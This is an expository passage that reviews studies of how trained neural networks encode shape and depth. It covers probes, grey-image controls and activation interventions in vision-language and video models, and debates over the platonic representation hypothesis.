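A network can acquire a simpler sensitivity to shape without depth values. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained small transformers on video from head-mounted cameras worn by adults. The training made each network's activations similar for images that occurred within about 0.3 seconds of each other and different for images further apart. Pandey and colleagues then compared the activations for four shapes in four colours. Before training, the activations were similar for objects of the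 same colour, but after training they were similar for objects of the same shape in every network except the smallest.

They then simulated an experiment on newborn chicks. Justin Wood had raised chicks in a white chamber where the only object was a picture on a screen. It turned once every six seconds and had a different shape and colour on each of its two faces. The chicks went on to recognise objects by shape, which looks like good evidence for innate knowledge, since one object seems too little to learn from. Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, collected 80,000 images from a simulated animal moving around inside, and trained their networks on them. Again, the larger networks changed from grouping by colour to grouping by shape.

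Whether the networks learned to group by shape depended on how the simulated animal moved. When the experimenters shuffled the images, the networks did not learn to do so. When they kept the animal's head still or made it jump from place to place, most networks learned only partly. In one of these restricted conditions, 4 out of 10 networks learned to group by shape, compared with 9 out of 10 when the animal explored freely. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, succeeded in nearly every restricted condition and failed only with shuffled images. Built-in assumptions about images can therefore replace some experience, although these assumptions do not involve symmetry.

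Networks trained on movement alone, without altered images, kept grouping by colour. A red object stays red from one moment to the next, so the networks could reliably use colour to tell which images belonged together. In the main experiments, the program also altered the training images at random. When Pandey and colleagues tested these alterations one at a time, blurring, cropping and mirroring made no difference, but turning some images grey or shifting their colours made the networks group by shape.

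Pandey and colleagues argue that real eyes have a similar effect, because the receptors that respond to colour are packed most densely at the centre of the retina and much more sparsely elsewhere. Networks trained on video that was coloured only in a small central area, and grey elsewhere, also learned to group by shape. With the simplest artificial retinas, a larger coloured area prevented this. In general, the networks turned to shape once colour became unreliable. This shows that a chick could learn to use shape from what it sees in the chamber, but not that chicks do learn it that way. The test is also modest, since grouping red and blue versions of one shape requires very little accuracy about the shape.

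### Squares and irregular quadrilaterals

If a network and people treat the same pairs of shapes as similar, they may be using similar properties of those shapes. Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* with 11 four-sided figures, from a square to one with no equal sides, equal angles or parallel edges. They asked 330 people online to find the one figure with a different shape among nine that varied in size and orientation. Two shapes counted as similar if people were slow to tell them apart or made mistakes.

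Sablé-Meyer and colleagues tried to predict these similarities between figures in two ways. They listed each figure's regularities, such as right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths, and counted the differences between the lists. They also compared the figures' activations in a convolutional network designed to imitate the brain's visual pathway. Both methods helped, but the list had 3.6 times the weight of the network. When they left out the figures that have familiar names, the list still had more weight, but its lead was smaller.

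Their earlier work compared people with baboons. People made fewer than 5 per cent errors when looking for an odd figure among squares or rectangles, and more than 40 per cent among irregular figures. Baboons showed no such advantage for regular figures, and convolutional networks predicted the baboons' behaviour well.

These results fit Pizlo's emphasis on regularity, but the figures are flat, so seeing them didn't require recovering depth. The results also don't show a permanent difference between people and machines. In brain recordings by Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, convolutional networks matched only the early response to the figures. Either the list of regularities or a larger, more modern network could account for the later response.

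### Right answers for different reasons

A viewer can score well on the odd-one-out task while misperceiving every shape. Suppose the first image shows the 1:1:2 carton from earlier sections with its long side across the view, the second shows the same carton with its long side pointing away, and the third shows a 1:1:3 box with its long side across. Anna, who sees everything compressed in depth by 15 per cent, sees relative lengths of 2.35, 1.70 and 3.53 instead of 2, 2 and 3. She still correctly picks the third box.

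If the third box is 1:1:1.7 instead, it looks to her like 1:1:2, halfway between the two views of the carton, and she will choose the wrong image. So the task can expose her error only if the objects are similar enough. It can never expose Ben's constant error, because the two cartons look identical to him.

An observer might also succeed without estimating proportions. Bonnen and colleagues examined examples of how VGGT relates two images and found that it linked a point on a chair in one view to the same part of the chair in the other. A system that recovers shape would do this, but so would one that matches distinctive patches of surface. Giving all the objects the same plain material would make such matching harder.

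VGGT allows a more direct test because it outputs a depth for every pixel. An experimenter could calculate the carton's proportions from those depths and compare them with 1:1:2, without the matching task that experiments on people require. A correct result would show that the network's output is accurate for that carton, but the network might have relied on symmetry, shading or the usual proportions of cartons. Experimenters can alter these one at a time to see which changes make the output wrong, but this will identify only the properties they think to alter.

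## Evidence from inside trained vision models

Researchers can also examine the activations of a network such as VGGT, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to find out what the network relies on when it outputs a carton's proportions. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts a property such as depth from the activations, to learn what information the activations contain. They can also compare activations across several networks to see where the networks agree, and alter a network's activations to see whether its output depends on them.

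### Probing video models for three-dimensional structure

A network that learns from video has more evidence about depth than one that learns from single photographs, because a moving camera shows the same scene from many directions. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed several such networks. Most were video generators, which learn to turn noise into realistic clips and receive no depth measurements. The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and collected its activations for four frames of each clip. They then trained a small transformer to predict the 3D position of every visible point, the depth of each pixel and the position of the camera from these activations.

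To score the predicted points, they removed differences in overall size, position and orientation between the predicted and reference points, then measured the remaining distances. Shape does not depend on these properties, so the test applies the metric standard to the whole scene. Activations that gave a carton proportions of 1:1:1.7 would add to the error. The table gives the errors in arbitrary units, where lower is better.

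| Network | How it learned | Error, single objects | Error, large scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | From separate images | 0.56 | 2.81 |
| V-JEPA | From video, without labels | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| WAN2.1-14B | By generating video | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Fast3R | By predicting 3D points directly | 0.26 | 1.38 |

WAN2.1 came close to Fast3R on the single objects, even though Fast3R had trained on that collection of clips. On the large scenes, which were new to Fast3R, WAN2.1 did better. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so its results show how well the probe can combine frames by itself. DINOv2's activations were about as good as V-JEPA's for depth within a frame, but much worse when points from different frames had to fit together.

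Huang and colleagues got the reference points by running VGGT on every frame of each clip, and judged the result more accurate than the measurements supplied with the clips. The errors therefore measure distance from another network's output, so any mistake that VGGT always makes would count as correct.

A probe can also compute some of the geometry itself. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether activations encode surface orientation, the direction each patch of surface faces, using a probe that must give the directions for all views in a single frame of reference. The paper argues that the probe only reads out structure already present in the activations, but the probe also combines information across views, which is part of the problem a vision system has to solve. Comparing networks tested with the same kind of probe, as in the table, is safer than relying on any single score.

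### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed even when the model's answers don't depend on the information the probe reads. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's position. They trained probes on the activations from which the model produces its answer. Then they replaced each picture with a plain grey rectangle and asked the same questions. Guessing would be right half the time.

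| Direction | Model's answers right | Probe right | Answers right with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82% | 85% | 49% |
| Above or below | 59% | 94% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 31% | 77% | 45% |

The model clearly used the picture to judge left and right. For above and below, the probe's score suggested that the model's activations contained the answer but the model did not use it. When Liao and colleagues amplified the corresponding signal, accuracy rose from 59 to 79 per cent. But it rose by almost as much when the picture was grey, so the improvement did not come from the picture.

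Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above". This can't be the whole explanation, because "above" was the right answer to only 31 per cent of the questions. Even with no picture, the amplified model did better than the 69 per cent it would have scored by always answering "below", so the wording of the questions must have helped, perhaps because lamps are usually above tables. To find out where the probe's information came from, researchers have to test the probe with a grey image, as well as the model's answers.

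The models' answers about depth were less accurate than guessing, and giving the models the picture made the answers even less accurate. Liao and colleagues found the same three patterns across fourteen models, and the depth reversal emerged as models within a family grew larger. A model that always swapped front and back would lose no information but would still give wrong answers, like the viewer who sees the world reversed left to right.

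### Changing the depth signal

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, combined a probe, a grey-image control and an intervention. They created scenes with two simple objects and asked which was closer to the camera. Nearer things usually sit lower in a photograph. Among pairs of objects at clearly different heights in the picture, the lower one was nearer 76 per cent of the time. In some scenes they placed the nearer object higher instead. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 94 per cent of scenes where the usual cues agreed with depth, but on only 43 per cent of scenes where height was misleading. All eleven models they tested did much worse when such cues conflicted with depth.

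Zou and Marttinen's probe averages the activations of the image patches that cover each object, subtracts one average from the other, and adds up the differences using fixed weights. The sign of the total indicates which object is nearer. They fitted the weights on scenes in which neither height nor size in the picture predicted depth. In scenes where height was misleading, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time, while the model was right 43 per cent. When a grey image replaced the picture, the probe's accuracy fell to 63 per cent on these scenes and from 83 to 40 per cent on photographs, so it had been using information from the picture.

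The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. For each picture, Zou and Marttinen calculated

*z* = *v* · (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

where *v* is the direction and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average activations for the two objects. If *z* was positive, they pushed the first object's activations along *v* and the second object's the opposite way. If *z* was negative, they reversed both pushes. This strengthens whatever depth order the activations already contain, and it doesn't use the correct answer.

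The model's accuracy rose from 43 to 71 per cent when height was misleading and from 50 to 91 per cent when size was. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the push shifted the answers in the opposite direction. Telling the model to ignore height and size lowered its accuracy.

The later layers can therefore use the depth signal, but it is less clear that they normally do, since a property can be easy to read and still have little effect on the answer. For the rendered scenes, Zou and Marttinen chose a push as long as the average activation vector, which is a large change. Without it, the model's answers varied only weakly with the depth signal on those scenes, though they followed it more closely on photographs. Some other models barely responded to the push. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy rose from 34 to 38 per cent when height misled, and Gemma-4-31B got worse on photographs.

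An intervention can also fail to change a model's answer because it misses part of the signal or because later layers correct the change. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the activations of coloured squares together with those of the background around them switched the model's answer about the squares' left-to-right order. The paper concludes that background patches carry some of the information about order. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) changed a depth signal in a vision transformer and tracked the effect through later layers. A change at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect one layer later, but a change at layer 1 kept only 12 per cent, because later layers partly recalculate depth.

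Zou and Marttinen's probe detects only which of two objects is nearer, not the shape of either. A model that compressed all depths by 15 per cent would still get a perfect score.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Probes compare a network with the world or a stand-in for it, but researchers have also compared networks with one another, reasoning that networks trained on different data would agree only if they were all approaching the truth. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable networks recover the reality that casts them.

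Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks. For each image, they found the images with the most similar activations in each network, and measured how much these sets of neighbours overlapped between networks. Networks that did well on more test tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared vision networks, which processed 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, with language networks, which processed the captions. Better language networks agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement.

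*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three reasons for convergence between networks. Large networks can get closer to the best solution, training tends to favour simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The last reason is close to Dalla Riva's theorem about many tasks. But that theorem does not determine how percepts are arranged, so if two networks arrange their representations alike, simplicity or some other pressure must also be responsible.

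Huh and colleagues also prove a result about what the shared representation would be. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the best such network, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If cups and saucers occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. Pictures and sentences that record the same events with the same frequencies give the same similarities, so the networks agree.

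This formula describes which things occur together, so it captures a carton's proportions only if cartons of different proportions occur with different things. The proof also assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event. Photographs violate that assumption because the carton and a half-size copy at half the distance look the same. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails when observations lose information, and they expect agreement to be limited to what the two kinds of data share.

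Their closest test of a perceived property concerns colour. Language networks arranged colour words much as people arrange colours by appearance, and an analysis of which colours occur together in photographs produced a similar arrangement. This doesn't support the view that shape is special, because Locke classed colour with the qualities that exist only in relation to an observer.

### How much the networks agree

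Some of the reported agreement is an artefact of measurement. Networks with longer lists of activations score higher on many similarity measures, even when the lists are random. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture and counting only agreement above a level that the shuffled data rarely reached.

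Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. On a measure that compares the whole arrangement of activations, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove the trend in the overall arrangement, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

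Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the pool they are drawn from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million. The ten-neighbour agreement score between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept far more of their agreement. In a small pool, a picture of a car may have only one other car to be near. In a large one, the vision network may place the picture nearest a car in the same pose, while the language network may place its caption nearest one about the same model of car. Agreement stayed steady when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the pool. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the newest language networks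 no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning.

Shared design can produce agreement without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The effect that Gröger and colleagues describe may have raised the first figure, but untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high raw score can't be evidence of such learning.

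The best evidence for the hypothesis now comes from an experiment that altered a model's activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction of change in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The sets of directions from vision and language models mostly match after a single rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to part of a picture's activations, a vision-language model reported that object in that part of the picture. The agreement therefore extends to how the models use their activations, but the study tested only the names of things, not their proportions.

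### Agreement and shared error

Even perfect agreement would not show that the networks are accurate. Suppose every network encoded a box of proportions 1:1:*r* as 1:1:0.85*r*. The networks would agree completely, and each box would have the same nearest neighbours as in an accurate network, so comparing neighbours would not reveal the error. Real networks can share an error too. Cues that usually go with depth mislead all eleven of Zou and Marttinen's models in the same direction, even though the models come from five families.

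*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that what the hypothesis counts as a representation of the world may be a spurious correlation, and calls for analyzing how a system uses its activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess a claim that two networks have converged until we specify which differences between them to ignore, and on which inputs. Klein's geometries solve a similar problem for shape. If a researcher ignores every difference that a linear transformation can remove, and compares 1,000 pictures in networks that describe each picture with 2,000 numbers, almost any two networks will match.

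Agreement between networks about neighbours is a weak result by the definitions used for human percepts, because it preserves one relation among things but not their distances. Edelman's standard is that similarities among percepts should mirror similarities among things. Agreement between networks can't show this, because it doesn't compare the percepts directly with the things.

### What the training tasks require

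Dalla Riva's theorem gives a reason, independent of comparisons between networks, to expect some accuracy. If a fixed encoding has enough capacity and serves many tasks as well as possible, it gives different representations to states that the tasks distinguish. Huang and colleagues' results fit this, because a video generator has to keep a scene consistent as the camera moves and so can use distinctions that DINOv2 doesn't need. A large network may also keep information that none of its tasks need, and a probe could still read it.

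Networks can also violate the theorem's assumptions. Dalla Riva notes that a proof that training leads a network to the best encoding would need different mathematics from the proof about natural selection.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, changes an encoding that the theorem treats as fixed. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's agreement with language networks fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. Even fine-tuning aimed at three-dimensional structure had mixed effects on the video generator CogVideoX. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned version, Aether, had lower error than CogVideoX on large scenes (1.57 against 1.75) but slightly higher error on single objects (0.50 against 0.49).

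Attention can make the encoding depend on the question. In many vision-language models, each part of the input can draw only on earlier parts, so the question can alter the picture's activations only if it comes first. The activations that produce the answer depend on the question in either order. In Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes, probes of these answer activations mostly failed to identify which object was nearer, yet in Qwen3-VL-8B they identified the letter of the correct option with up to 91 per cent accuracy. In these activations, the model has something like an interface strategy, which keeps what the current task rewards and makes the state of the world hard to recover. The picture's activations are closer to the fixed encoding that Dalla Riva describes.

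### Learning to predict

Byrnes gives a more general reason to expect a match, which doesn't depend on counting tasks. Suppose a machine gives off light that reaches a sensor, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model to predict the sensor's readings. Byrnes argues that some part of the model will often come to resemble the machine, because a model with the right structure predicts very well. If someone finds such a resemblance, the pressure to reduce prediction errors is a far more likely explanation than coincidence.

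The argument is a convincing explanation of a match already found, but a weaker basis for predicting one. Byrnes says that the match occurs often but not always. Learning to predict favours only distinctions that affect the predictions. Someone who learned only from silhouettes like the Spinning Dancer could predict every frame without settling which way she turns. A network trained on photographs benefits from the rule that things lower in the image are nearer, which is true of most photographs but false of the scenes that Zou and Marttinen built.

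A reader objected that resemblance can't explain how people think about things they know little about, such as whatever is inside a closed suitcase. Byrnes replied that the idea of a match has clear cases and borderline ones, and that in borderline cases one should say which aspects match and which don't.

### Saying that a representation is accurate

The same advice suggests a procedure for networks:

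1. Name the property. "Depth" could mean which of two objects is nearer, a distance in metres, or the relative positions of all the points on a surface.
2. State the standard of match. This could be order, affine shape, or metric shape within some tolerance. Say also where the reference values come from.
3. Give the range of conditions, including the kinds of scene and viewpoint, and whether the usual cues agree with the property.
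4. Give the evidence that the model uses it. Replace the picture with a grey one for both the probe and the answers, alter the activations with random changes as a control, and check that the unaltered answers vary with the probe's reading.

The table applies these steps to three of the results.

| Model and property | Standard of match | Conditions | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B: positions of visible points | Metric apart from overall size, judged against VGGT | Clips of single objects and large scenes | None, since Huang and colleagues only read the activations |
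| Qwen3-VL-8B: which object is nearer | Order only | Simple rendered scenes in which height misleads | Strengthening the signal corrects many answers, but unaltered answers follow it only weakly |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: left or right | Order only | Questions about direction from the camera | Answers fall to chance with a grey image |

Only the WAN2.1 result meets a metric standard, and it is the one result without evidence that the model uses the information it encodes. To test whether it does, an experimenter could look for the activations that encode a carton's relative length, change the encoded value from 2 to 3, and check whether the generator then produces a longer carton as the camera moves around it.
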